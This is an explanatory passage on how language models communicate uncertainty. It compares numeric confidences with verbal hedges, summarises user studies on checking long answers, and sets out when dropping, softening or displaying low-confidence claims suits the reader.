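Numbers are more precise and less ambiguous than words, but people find words more natural, according to research cited in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. The paper's own experiments found that a model could learn to use either about equally well. It suggests that software could convert numbers into hedges chosen to match how each reader interprets those words. Of the methods surveyed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 61% use numbers and only 19% work hedges naturally into the answer. That paper attributes the preference for numbers to how easy they are to extract and evaluate, which has little to do with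 what helps readers.

Precise numbers don't guarantee better decisions either. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people accepted an AI system's advice more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. In the tests by Band and colleagues, people inferred confidence from whole paragraphs quite well, but did not have to use it to make decisions.

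Readers of a long answer must also choose what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve daily chatbot users to think aloud while marking doubtful passages in biographies and in explanations of events and science. The participants marked single words, sentences and whole sections, as well as conflicts between facts, such as an object described as observed in 1054 and first detected in 1968. A confidence on each claim can miss such a conflict. Very specific details made participants suspicious, but so did vague ones, which is another reason to soften claims only where necessary.

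Mei and colleagues then built a system that groups the doubtful points, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do. Eighteen people with limited time for checking used both this system and a version that showed only confidence marks. They checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the task less demanding with the full system. The study compared complete interfaces, so it doesn't show which feature helped, or whether confidence marks are better than none.

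### Matching the use to the text

Dropping low-confidence claims suits text that people or programs will use without checking, as long as nobody assumes the text is complete. It would be dangerous in a list of a patient's allergies, where a reader could take a missing entry to mean that the patient doesn't have that allergy. Overconfidence near the threshold lets false claims through, and underconfidence removes true ones without readers being able to tell.

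Softening works for dates, places and quantities that are still useful when approximate, but not for drug doses or legal citations. When claims are softened, underconfidence is harder to notice than overconfidence, because it replaces exact facts with vague ones and readers can't tell that the model could have been more precise. Each softened claim also needs an accurate confidence of its own. If a model gives a painter's birth date as "the late 1940s" with 95% confidence and the painter was born in 1951, the claim is still wrong and the error is harder to spot.

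Showing confidences suits readers who have the time and means to check claims. These readers apply their own thresholds, so they can be misled by errors in the numbers that a fitted threshold would compensate for. In the ten-claim example, an editor who prints anything above 85% would print all five claims stated at 90%, although only 80% of them are true. Correcting the numbers would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if the low confidences were on the wrong claims, because readers would then spend their time checking true statements.
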